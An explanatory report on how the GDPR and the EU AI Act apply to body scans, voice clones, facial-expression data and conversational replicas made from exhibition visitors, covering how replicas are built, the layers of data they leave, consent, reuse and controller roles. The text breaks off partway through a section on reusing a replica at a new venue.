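# Consent and data protection for body scans and voice clones taken from members of the public

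## How a visitor's scan, voice and expressions become a lasting replica

At some exhibitions, visitors scan their bodies, record their voices and show their faces to a camera. Software turns this data into a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real person's body, face or voice that can move, speak or answer as if it were that person. Visitors to the null² pavilion at Expo 2025 in Osaka, for example, made theirs with phone apps before they arrived (Ochiai, *null²*, 2025).

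Data protection law governs what operators may do with a visitor's scan, voice and expressions. In the European Union the main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It sets conditions for handling information about people and gives them rights, including the right to ask for erasure. The GDPR is awkward to apply to a replica because software makes the replica in steps, most of which leave files behind, and several companies may hold those files.

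### The body

A body capture starts with photographs of the visitor, or with a video filmed by moving a phone around them. Software works out the shape of the body and stores it in one of two common forms. A mesh is a surface of small triangles with an image of skin and clothing stretched over it. A Gaussian splat model is a cloud of soft coloured blobs, each with its own position, size, orientation and transparency, which blend into a lifelike picture from any angle. To make either form move, the software rigs the model by fitting a skeleton inside it and linking every point of the surface to the nearby bones.

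Avatar researchers often combine the two forms. In the design common to the systems reviewed in *Scanline-Aware Animatable Gaussian Avatars from Rolling-Shutter Videos* (2026), a standard mesh of a human body sits underneath and carries the blobs. When the skeleton moves, each point goes to a weighted average of the places where the separate bones would take it:

x′ = w₁T₁x + w₂T₂x + …

Here x is the point's position in a neutral pose, T₁ and T₂ are the movements of the bones, and the weights w add up to one. A point on the elbow might take half its movement from the upper arm and half from the forearm.

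*RAGA* (Mubashshira, Quarles and Desai, 2026) builds a full-body avatar from a single photograph in 1.08 seconds on a laptop, then animates it at about 20 frames a second. Separate sets of numbers control the shape, pose and facial expression of the underlying mesh. The shape numbers come from the person in the photograph, but the pose and expression numbers can come from a video of anybody, so the replica can make movements that the person never made.

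A photograph taken from the front does not show someone's back, and the software fills the gap with a guess that it has learned from images of other people. RAGA improves the guess when later images arrive. It flattens each image onto a map of the body surface, U, and gives every spot on the map a weight w, which is highest where the camera faced the surface squarely and zero where the camera could not see it. Then it keeps two running totals:

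Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + wₙUₙ and Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ + wₙ

The avatar's appearance comes from the average, Sₙ / Wₙ. The visual gain is modest, at 0.49 decibels on a standard measure of image fidelity across 163 test clips and 0.68 on views turned well away from the original photograph. The totals Sₙ and Wₙ matter more for data protection, because the software no longer needs a photograph once it has added it to them. An operator could therefore delete every picture, truthfully tell the visitor so, and still hold an avatar that looks like them.

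### The voice

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. The quicker way to make one is zero-shot cloning, which imitates a voice from a short recording without retraining the speech model. Usually, a separate program called an encoder first converts the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the person sounds. The speech model then produces audio from a text and that list.

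*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can clone a voice from an embedding, a list of just 192 numbers. On a 100-point scale of similarity to the original speaker, speech cloned from the embedding alone scored 81.2, and speech cloned from the recording itself scored 69.8. The scale deserves some suspicion, since genuine second recordings of the same speakers scored only 73.8, and the developers had used the same similarity measure as a reward in training. But 192 numbers are clearly enough to copy a voice, and whoever holds them doesn't need the recording. The copying doesn't need a data centre either, since the model's weights are public and it generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone.

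Encoders of this kind often come from speaker verification, the technology that checks whether a caller is who they claim to be, as the overview of methods in *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) shows. The embedding, the list of numbers that lets a machine imitate a voice, may therefore also let it recognise that voice. According to the *Unmute Voice Donation Project Privacy Policy* of Kyutai, a French AI laboratory that collects recordings from volunteers, embeddings may be used to identify speakers as well as to mimic them. An embedding used for identification is a biometric template, a compact numerical summary of a face, body, voice or movement that is used to recognise a person.

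Some systems work from the recording directly. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of openly released models that can clone a voice either from an embedding, which is a numerical representation of the voice, or from the recording and its transcript. The developers found that the embedding suited real-time use, while the recording and transcript preserved more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. The voice company ElevenLabs also uses the recording as a live reference for its instant clones, according to its *Voice cloning*. When a system uses the recording every time it generates speech, the recording is in effect the clone, so an operator who wants the clone has a reason to keep the recording.

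Fine-tuning takes longer but copies a voice more closely. The developer continues training the speech model on one person's speech, which changes the model's parameters. ElevenLabs does this for its "professional" clones. *Alania-2*, a Turkish speech system (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), instead leaves the shared model unchanged and trains a small file of extra parameters for each customer's voice. Training takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. In a test with four speakers, it raised similarity to the real voice from 0.65 to 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match.

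The amount of speech needed to clone a voice depends on the product. ElevenLabs gives its recommended lengths in *Instant voice cloning*, and Microsoft publishes the limits for two of its services in *Get a speaker profile ID for the personal voice* and *MAI Voice 2 Model Card*.

| System | Method | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | Zero-shot | 3 seconds |
| Alania-2, instant | Zero-shot | 3 to 30 seconds; 20 to 30 works best |
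| Microsoft, MAI-Voice-2 | Short audio prompt | 5 to 60 seconds |
| Microsoft, personal voice | Short audio prompt | 5 to 90 seconds |
| ElevenLabs, instant | Zero-shot | At least 10 seconds; 1 to 2 minutes recommended |
| Alania-2, professional | Fine-tuning | 1 to 5 minutes |
| ElevenLabs, professional | Fine-tuning | 30 to 180 minutes |

The shortest recording times quoted for voice cloning are minimums, and they produce worse clones. Saygili and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.56 from five seconds of speech and up to 0.67 from 20 to 30 seconds, but at 60 seconds their instant clones began to garble the text. A visitor who answers two or three questions aloud at an exhibit has probably said enough for a usable clone, even if nobody intended to make one.

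### The face and the conversation

To capture a face, software follows it through a video and records numbers for each frame, either the positions of tracked points, such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the eyelids, or animation values, such as how far the jaw has dropped. These numbers can animate an avatar. *Learning Semantic Inpainting for Animatable Gaussian Head Avatars* (2026) describes a method that builds a complete head from one image in a single pass and lets a user control its expressions in real time.

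A program can also use the same numbers to guess emotion, for instance by labelling raised mouth corners as happiness. An exhibit that only makes an avatar smile when the visitor smiles can discard the numbers after each frame. An emotion label is a new claim about the person that may be wrong, and someone has to decide whether to keep or delete it.

A replica can talk without any record of how its owner's face moves. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for text to speech* explains how the company's avatars can speak any text. Software breaks the text into speech sounds, a voice model predicts the acoustics, and a second model predicts the lip movements that fit them.

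In a conversational exhibit, the words the replica speaks come from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model starts with no information about the visitor, so the software gives it facts the visitor has supplied, such as a name, a job, opinions and stories from earlier chats. The software typically adds these before each question so that the model's reply fits them, and a speech model then reads the reply aloud in the cloned voice. The null² app built each profile from the user's conversations with their own replica, so the profile grew with use. Such a profile can be the most revealing part of the replica, since it may name relatives or mention an illness and, unlike an embedding, can be read by anyone.

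### Four layers of data

These processes leave four layers of data: the raw capture, a template or embedding computed from it, a trained model or avatar, and the replica's output.

| Layer | Body and face | Voice | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capture | Photographs, phone scan, video | Recording | Chats, typed answers |
| Template or embedding | Shape numbers, tracked points, expression values | Speaker embedding | Profile |
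| Trained model or avatar | Rigged mesh or splat model | Fine-tuned speech model or add-on file | Language model, if the operator trains it on the chats |
| Output | Images and videos of the avatar | Synthetic speech | Replies |

Not every system creates or keeps every layer. A zero-shot clone has no trained model of its own, and a system that makes an avatar from a photograph may use a template for a fraction of a second and never save it. But each layer, once it exists, works without the one before. An avatar can move without the original photographs, and a sound file still plays after the model that made it has been deleted. Deleting one layer therefore leaves the others intact unless the operator has set up its systems to delete them too.

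Microsoft's customers can delete the voice sample behind a personal voice, but Microsoft may keep a copy of the resulting voice model for as long as necessary, solely to protect the security and integrity of its services. As Microsoft points out, its custom voice models contain no audio recordings, but this offers the person little reassurance because the model's purpose is to produce new audio in their voice. Microsoft does not store speech that it generates in real time, while the output of longer jobs stays in cloud storage until someone deletes it. Neither rule affects files that the customer has already downloaded.

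Saygili and colleagues are stricter about the early layers of data. They never store speaker embeddings, and they delete uploaded recordings seven days after training. They keep the add-on file that contains the trained voice, because the customer needs it to use the voice, and their serving system keeps more copies in memory and on disk for speed. A visitor told only about the seven-day rule could easily think that the trained voice is deleted too.

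A clone's output can be used to make another clone. Given the recording lengths above, half a minute of clean synthetic speech would be enough. Synthetic speech can also be used to train a whole model. Saygili and colleagues trained a small speech model on about 1,790 hours of synthetic speech in a single voice, and it misread only about one word in a hundred on a public test. They measured how clearly the model spoke but not how closely it matched the voice, so the experiment shows that this method can produce intelligible speech but not whether it preserves the likeness. Publishing a voice is even harder to reverse. Kyutai promises to remove a volunteer's voice from its public dataset on request, but warns that it cannot guarantee that people who already have a copy will stop using it.

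### Who holds which layer

A visitor to one exhibit usually deals with several organisations. The venue or event organiser runs the site and often the ticketing. An artist or studio designs the work and decides what the replica is for. An app maker builds the software that scans and records the visitor. Cloud companies store the files, and model suppliers turn them into avatars and voices. LiveKit, for example, runs a platform for voice applications. According to its *Privacy Policy*, when a customer uploads a voice sample for cloning, LiveKit sends it to the outside speech suppliers the customer has chosen. LiveKit has opted out, on the customer's behalf, of letting those suppliers train their models on the samples.

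The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) defines a controller as the body that "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of handling personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a museum commissions a talking replica and hires a cloud company to store the scans, the museum is normally the controller and the cloud company a processor. If the museum decides the purposes jointly with a studio, the two may be joint controllers.

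The roles of controller and processor determine who answers for compliance and how people can exercise their rights, according to *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. A processor may choose the hardware, software and security measures, as a summary of the draft guidelines in Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board publishes guidelines on the concepts of controller* explains, but the controller has to approve how the work is done. The same summary notes that one company can be a controller for some operations and a processor for others.

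The rules that apply to a visitor's voice recording can depend on whose app collected it. Under ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy*, updated in October 2026, the company acts as a processor when its technology powers the voice in another firm's service, and that firm's contract governs the data. For people who use ElevenLabs directly, the company sets purposes of its own, which include training its AI models, and it keeps the data it generates about a voice for up to three years after the person's last contact, or longer where the law allows. The policy refers questions about data handled for a business customer back to that customer, so a visitor whose voice reached ElevenLabs through an exhibition's app has to ask the exhibition's side what has become of it.

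## Which of the captured data the GDPR protects, and how strongly

An exhibition's duties to a visitor depend on how the GDPR classes the data it holds. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. An operator may handle personal data if it has one of six legal grounds, which include consent and a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not override. It may not handle special-category data, the kinds listed in Article 9, unless an exception applies, and for an exhibition the realistic exception is explicit consent. Most of the uncertainty about body scans and voice clones concerns biometric data, because only some of it counts as special-category data.

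### The three tests

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A file can qualify without a name on it. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a person is identifiable if the operator or anybody else could pick them out by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

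Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm" the unique identification of that person. The article gives facial images as an example, but under Recital 51 a photograph counts only when someone processes it by a technical means that allows identification. The face template that a phone computes to unlock itself is therefore biometric data, but an ordinary holiday photo is not.

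Article 9(1) lists the special categories: data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership; genetic data; data about health, sex life or sexual orientation; and biometric data processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Biometric data used for a replica, which by definition make it possible to identify the person, therefore fall under this last category only if the operator processes them for that purpose.

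### Scans, photographs and recordings

A photograph of a visitor is personal data, and so is a recording of their voice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has written guidance on photo booths, which are similar to scanning booths. Under that guidance, running a photo booth always involves processing personal data, however briefly the machine keeps the pictures, because collecting and erasing them are processing too. An exhibit that deletes each scan within seconds still has to meet the GDPR's conditions for those seconds.

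The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, such as a visitor scanning a friend for fun. Under Recital 18, it still applies to the company that supplies the app.

Raw captures are not usually biometric data, because biometric data must result from "specific technical processing". Recital 51 makes this point only about photographs, but a plain sound recording has not been through such processing either. Showing a face or carrying a voice does not by itself make a capture special-category data, although the capture may reveal something else on the Article 9 list.

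### Templates and embeddings

If an exhibit computes a speaker embedding from a visitor's spoken answers and uses it only to make their avatar talk, the embedding is personal data because the operator can link it to the visitor's account. It is very probably biometric data too, because it can often be used to recognise the visitor's voice, whether or not anyone does so. Body-shape data are harder to classify. A coarse set of values may fit thousands of people, while a detailed set may fit only one, and experiments are needed to determine how well such data identify individuals.

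The exhibit's operator already knows whom each avatar represents, so it does not use the embedding to identify anyone. On a plain reading, Article 9 therefore does not apply to the embedding, and the operator can look for an ordinary legal ground instead of asking for explicit consent.

The wording favours this reading, because the phrase about purpose would be redundant if all biometric data were special-category data. The rest of the GDPR, including its limits on reuse, still protects the visitor. An operator that later ran the embeddings through a recognition system would need an Article 9 exception.

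The danger of a stolen voice embedding does not depend on the purpose it was made for. A thief could use one taken from an exhibit to get past a bank's voice check. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) describes the voice as both biometric and uniquely identifying, whatever its use. It compiles 82 risks of voice generation from 1,067 incident reports by people in the United States, along with incident databases and Reddit discussions, and one of its six main categories is authentication and cybersecurity.

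As the text stands, Article 9 should probably be read narrowly, so that an embedding gets the GDPR's strongest protection only once somebody starts using it for recognition. Identification in Article 9 most naturally means establishing or confirming who someone is, and an avatar that sounds like Anna doesn't establish who is at the microphone. One could also argue that a clone's whole purpose is to identify somebody uniquely, because it succeeds only if listeners recognise the person, but this stretches the wording.

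Some voice services guard against impostors by checking that the voice reading a consent statement matches the voice in the sample. That check confirms identity, so it falls under Article 9 even if the cloning does not. A careful operator may therefore face stricter rules than one that skips the check.

### Health and ethnic origin

Article 9 can also cover a scan or voice recording as data about health or ethnic origin, and those categories apply whatever the purpose of the processing. Article 4(15) defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. A full-body scan may show a prosthetic leg or a curved spine. A voice recording may reveal a stammer or slurring from a stroke, and an accent may suggest where someone's family comes from.

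The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has read "revealing" in Article 9 broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, C-184/20, it held that Article 9 covers publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could indirectly disclose the official's sexual orientation. In its 2023 judgment on Meta and the German competition authority, C-252/21, it added that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the information is correct and whether the company was looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9.

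On that approach, a scan that shows a prosthesis is special-category data even if the exhibit only uses it to make a dancing avatar. The operator cannot know in advance which visitors will have a prosthesis, so it is safest to ask everyone for explicit consent.

Recital 51 supports a narrower reading. If skin colour or a pair of glasses were enough to make an image special-category data, nearly every photograph of a person would qualify, and the recital excludes that result. It is therefore uncertain where the line falls between a snapshot and a three-dimensional scan accurate enough to show a curved spine, but an operator that calculates body fat or posture from the scan is clearly processing special-category data.

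### Facial expressions and guessed emotions

Expression values are personal data as long as the operator can connect them to the visitor. They are rarely biometric data under the GDPR, because numbers that can animate anybody's face do not normally identify the visitor they came from.

An emotion label such as "happy" or "bored" is personal data too, even when it is wrong, because Article 4(1) covers any information relating to a person. Article 9 does not list emotions, so a label falls under it only if it reveals something the article does list, as "depressed" might reveal an illness.

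The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Its definition of biometric data resembles the GDPR's but leaves out the condition about unique identification, so the same expression values can be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

Recital 18 of the Act excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The definition therefore does not cover an avatar that copies a visitor's smile, but it does cover an exhibit that logs the visitor as happy or picks music to suit the mood it detects in their face or tone of voice. It does not cover a program that guesses mood from typed answers, because typed words are not biometric data.

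Article 50(3) of the Act requires whoever uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, clearly and no later than their first exposure. The duty does not include asking their permission, which remains a question for the GDPR. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the date set in the Act's timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition, but not this duty. Parliament approved simplification measures in June 2026 that keep the Act's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

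Using AI to infer emotions in workplaces or educational institutions has been prohibited since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A museum could break this rule by using the exhibit's mood detector on its own guides, even if it scanned no visitors.

### Trained models and what they produce

A company that has deleted the recordings may argue that the model trained on them is only a collection of parameters. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considered that argument in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request.

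In the board's view, some models contain personal data because their makers designed them to provide it. The first example in the passage, as quoted by the Swiss data-law site datenrecht.ch, is a generative model "fine-tuned on the voice recordings of an individual to mimic their voice", which "cannot be considered anonymous". The professional clones described earlier therefore contain personal data. By the same reasoning, so do the small add-on files that some systems train for each customer, even though those files contain no audio.

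The board's other example is a model designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. A talking replica closely fits that description if the operator has trained the replica's language model on the visitor's chats. A recognisable likeness relates to an identifiable person just as a photograph does, so a rigged avatar needs no special test.

Large speech models that are trained on thousands of speakers, and that anyone can then use for zero-shot cloning, need a case-by-case assessment of whether they are anonymous. The EDPB considers such a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into it, or extract their data by querying it. Regulators will look at the training data, how the developer protected privacy, who has access to the model, and the cost of an attack.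 Even if the model is anonymous, the embedding or recording that a venue feeds into it remains personal data.

The opinion does not cover special-category data, so it leaves open whether a fine-tuned voice model is biometric data. It probably is, because a model that speaks in someone's voice lets others recognise that person about as well as a recording does and, unlike a recording, results from technical processing. Whether Article 9 then applies depends on the purpose of the processing, as it does for an embedding.

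If a supplier used personal data unlawfully to train a voice model, a museum that rents the model may also be using it unlawfully, unless the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board therefore expects the museum to make its own appropriate checks on how the supplier trained the model. The declaration of conformity that the AI Act requires from some suppliers may not be enough.

Synthetic speech and avatar videos are personal data when people can tell whom they depict, even if that person never spoke the words or made the movements. Like photographs, they become biometric data once somebody processes them in a way that allows identification. The GDPR does not cover a replica after the person it depicts has died, although Recital 27 lets member states make their own rules for the data of the dead.

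### Files without names

Operators often replace a visitor's name with a code before sending files to a supplier. This is pseudonymisation, and the files are still personal data for an operator that keeps the list matching codes to names. In its judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU considered whether pseudonymised data are also personal data for a recipient such as the supplier.

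The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited the former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed some pseudonymised comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them that it would. The EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. A lower EU court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the CJEU set that court's judgment aside and sent the case back.

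According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If a recipient cannot identify the people concerned, the data may not be personal data in its hands. However, the duty to inform people arises when the controller collects their data, and it depends on whether the controller can identify them at that point. An exhibition must therefore tell visitors which companies will receive their data, even if it sends only pseudonymised files.

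The judges also held that opinions relate to the people who express them, and that a regulator can establish this without analysing the opinions' content, purpose or effects. This matters for the profile behind a conversational replica, which is largely a record of a visitor's views. The case arose under the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, but the reasoning carries over to the GDPR because both laws define personal data and pseudonymisation identically, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out.

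The ruling will probably be of limited use to replica companies. Deloitte received written comments, whereas a company that receives a lifelike face scan labelled with a code can still see the face. The ruling is more likely to help with a voice embedding, which means little to a supplier with no other voices to compare it with. A supplier that holds a large collection of named voices, however, may be able to identify the speaker.

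In July 2026, the EDPB adopted draft general guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), under which data may be anonymous for one holder and not for another. Consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* lists the draft's three criteria for anonymity: no combination of attributes in the data singles out one person, nobody can link the data to another dataset about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about the person from the data.

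The first criterion would be hard to meet for a detailed body scan, since few people share all their measurements, and the linkage criterion would be hard to meet for a voice. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) raises a similar problem for DNA. Even if a genetic dataset is kept from someone's relatives, others can still use the relatives' genetic information to identify that person. Any public video of the visitor could supply a matching voice sample.

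### Venues outside the EU

The GDPR protects people whatever their nationality, so a Japanese tourist scanned in Paris has the same rights under it as a Parisian. An EU citizen scanned in Osaka may have none, because under Article 3, citizenship alone does not make the GDPR apply.

Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers processing in the context of the activities of a controller's or processor's establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. If a French company runs a pavilion in Japan from its Paris office, the GDPR applies to the scans it makes there. Article 3(2) covers organisations with no EU establishment when they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

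Some visitors to null² may have used an app to make their replicas at home in Europe. Article 3(2) would not cover those scans merely because the app could be downloaded there. Recital 23 requires signs that the operator envisaged serving people in the EU, such as taking orders in a European language and currency that are not its own, or mentioning customers there. If the operator advertised the app to German travellers and priced it in euros, Article 3(2) would probably cover the scans they made in Germany. It would still not cover scans made at the venue.

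### The Digital Omnibus

These definitions may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act to cut compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Under its most disputed change, to Article 4(1), information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else could.

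Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, thinks this goes beyond *EDPS v SRB*. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes his warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". For replicas, suppliers in the middle of the chain would probably benefit. A company that animates coded body meshes could more easily claim that it holds no personal data and so has no obligations to the people scanned.

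Member states rejected the change. The Council, which represents their governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). The position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation. White reports that it also includes new safeguards under which companies could use sensitive data for biometric verification and for training AI models. The verification rule might help voice services that check a speaker's identity before cloning. The training rule matters more to visitors because it could let developers use some special-category data without explicit consent.

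Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until Parliament agrees its own position. Its members tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection and online privacy parts, according to the campaign group noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Parliament's talks then paused over a split inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. On 19 November 2026 a coalition was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice rights for simplification, as LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) reports. The GDPR's definitions were therefore unchanged as of early December 2026, and the table applies them to the four layers, with facial expressions and shared models listed separately.

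| Layer | Personal data? | Biometric data under the GDPR? | Special-category data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capture: photographs, scans, recordings | Yes | Not until someone processes it in a way that allows identification | If it reveals health, ethnic origin or another listed trait |
| Raw capture and profile: chats, opinions, personal facts | Yes | No | Often, since people mention illness, faith or politics |
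| Template: speaker embedding, face template | Yes, for anyone who can link it to the person | Yes, if it allows unique identification | Yes, if the purpose is to identify; probably not if it is only to animate |
| Template: body-shape numbers | Yes, for anyone who can link them to the person | Depends on how precise they are | As for an embedding, or if they reveal health |
| Expression values | Yes, while linked to the visitor | Rarely | Rarely |
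| Emotion label | Yes, even if wrong | No | Only if it reveals health or another listed trait |
| Model tuned to one voice | Yes | Probably | As for an embedding |
| Rigged avatar | Yes, if recognisable | Probably, if the likeness is close | If the purpose is to identify, or if it reveals a listed trait |
| Shared speech model trained on many people | Case by case | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Output: synthetic speech, avatar video | Yes, if recognisable | Not until someone processes it in a way that allows identification | If it reveals a listed trait |

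## What the GDPR requires on consent, reuse, retention and deletion

In an invented example, a privately run museum opens a six-month show with a booth that a design studio built. On the first day, cameras in the booth scan the body of a visitor called Marta, and a microphone records 30 seconds of her speech. Within minutes, a replica is telling other visitors about the exhibits in her voice. A year later, the studio wants to use the replica at a new venue. The museum and the studio chose the booth's purposes together, so they are joint controllers, and Marta can exercise her rights against either of them.

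### Consent at the booth

Consent is the obvious legal ground for making the replica. Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. If any of these conditions is missing, the consent is invalid, as the EDPB (2026) explains in a summary of its guidance. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) illustrate each condition with everyday cases. German regulators still followed these guidelines when they updated their own paper on consent in September 2026, according to DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz* (2026).

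Marta's consent is freely given if she can refuse without losing anything else. Under Article 7(4), consent is suspect when an operator makes a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service does not need, and Recital 43 adds a presumption that such consent is not free. The museum can't make entry conditional on a scan, because it can show Marta the rest of the exhibition without one. It may refuse to make her a replica if she refuses the scan, because the replica requires it.

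A show that consists only of visitors' replicas is a harder case, since the museum can argue that the scan is the service. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company that makes custom sports goggles asks short-sighted customers for their prescriptions, and customers who would rather not share them can buy standard goggles instead. This suggests that a museum could offer a ready-made avatar to anyone who doesn't want a scan. The alternative has to be genuinely equivalent and come from the same operator, so the museum can't send people to another museum. It also shouldn't charge more to visitors who refuse a scan. In another of the examples, a bank cannot raise its fees for customers who refuse to let third parties use their payment details for marketing. A small reward for taking part, such as a free print of the avatar, is probably fine, because the guidelines do not rule out every incentive.

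Consent is more doubtful if the museum belongs to a city or the state, because people may feel unable to refuse a public authority. The guidelines still accept consent where little is at stake. For example, a town may ask residents for email addresses to send them news of roadworks if the same news is on its website. An optional booth in a public museum looks similar.

Consent must also be specific to a purpose. If Marta agrees to a replica for this exhibition, her consent covers scanning her, storing the files and showing the result, because these all serve the same purpose. The studio needs new consent for any new purpose it thinks of later. The guidelines give the example of a cable television network that has its subscribers' consent to recommend films based on their viewing habits. If the network wants to let other companies target advertising at them, it needs new consent. Phrases such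 as "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague to count as a purpose.

For her consent to be informed, Marta needs to know at least who the controllers are, what each purpose is, what kinds of data the booth collects and that she can withdraw her consent. The request must name every controller that relies on her consent. If the screen names only the museum, the studio cannot rely on Marta's consent, even while the show is running. The request need not name a cloud company that only follows instructions, but the museum must still list the company or its category in its privacy notice.

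Unambiguous consent requires a deliberate action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Explicit consent, the exception in Article 9(2)(a), also requires an express statement. The booth's operator should ask Marta for explicit consent because a full-body scan may reveal something about her health. She can give it by ticking a box beside the words "I consent to this scan", but "I understand that the booth will scan me" isn't enough because it expresses knowledge, not agreement.

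Article 7(1) requires the controllers to be able to prove consent. A record of the tick, the time and the text on the screen is enough. A spoken "I agree" can also be valid, but the museum would then have a reason to keep a sample of Marta's voice after deleting everything else.

Marta's 30 seconds of speech may also include sensitive details. In September 2026 a court in Cologne ruled against Snap over the chatbot in its Snapchat app, and DataAgenda concludes from the ruling that Article 9 applies to such details even when users volunteer them. Having everyone read the same fixed sentence aloud avoids collecting the details that a prompt like "Tell us about yourself" invites.

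### Signs, bystanders and children

Entering past a sign that reads "By entering, you agree to a scan" does not count as consent. The EDPB says that scrolling down a web page can never count, and walking through a door is no clearer an indication of agreement. A sign can give visitors some of the information the GDPR entitles them to, and it can explain a gesture that does count. Under the EDPB's guidelines, waving at a smart camera can be consent if clear information ties the wave to one particular request and people can withdraw as easily as they waved. That would be ordinary consent, however, and a museum would struggle to show that a wave was the express statement Article 9 requires.

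The booth may capture the face and voice of the friend standing behind Marta, who has not consented. Notice alone is a weak remedy. According to DataAgenda's summary, a regulator's report on Meta's camera glasses found that the small recording light does not adequately inform people nearby and called for further notice, such as pictograms or speaking to them directly. A museum controls its own space, so it can do better with a closed booth, a directional microphone, and software that crops other people out before saving anything.

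Under Article 8, a parent must give or authorise consent for a child under 16, though member states may lower that age to 13. This rule applies only to online services offered directly to a child, so it could cover an app that scans children at home but does not cover a booth in a gallery. The GDPR sets no age for the booth, so whether a child can consent there depends on national law and on whether the child understands the request. A museum would be legally safer if it followed the Article 8 rule anyway and asked a parent to be present. For a school trip, it would need forms from the parents in advance, since a teacher does not normally have parental responsibility.

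Under the guidelines, controllers should also tell children, once they are old enough to decide for themselves, that they can withdraw the consent a parent gave. A museum that keeps a nine-year-old's replica would therefore have to find her again years later, which is a good reason not to keep it.

### Legitimate interests as an alternative

Article 6(1)(f) allows processing without consent if the controller has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. This appeals to exhibition organisers because they do not have to ask visitors for consent, and visitors have no consent to withdraw. Visitors instead have a right to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the controller must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

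There is a reasonable case for this approach. The EDPB itself worries about "click fatigue", where people get so many requests that they stop reading them. A museum that limits what it does with visitors' data and makes objecting easy might protect them better than one that gets thousands of them to tick consent boxes without reading. Legitimate interests is also a suitable legal basis for capturing bystanders by accident, provided the museum deletes their data quickly.

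Legitimate interests are a poor legal basis for the replica itself. The museum can easily ask for Marta's consent while she is standing in front of the machine, and a talking copy of her in a public gallery intrudes on her privacy much more than a security camera does. Legitimate interests are also not an exception to Article 9, so they can't justify using a scan that reveals her health. Public authorities can't rely on them for official tasks, which may rule them out for a state museum. Article 6(1)(b), which covers processing necessary for a contract, might cover making the replica that Marta ordered, but probably not showing it to strangers, and it is not an exception to Article 9 either.

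The controllers must choose the legal ground before they begin processing Marta's data. If her consent turns out to be invalid, or she withdraws it, they cannot switch to legitimate interests they never mentioned.

### Using the replica at a new venue

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) forbids controllers from reusing data in ways incompatible with the purpose they collected it for. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility. In C-77/21, a 2022 case about the Hungarian internet provider Digi, the CJEU said that these factors reflect the need for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the old purpose and the new one.

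The studio's best argument is the link between the original purpose and the new one. If the same exhibition moves to another city, Marta's replica will be used in the same way there. The argument is weaker if the new venue is a trade fair or a shopping centre.

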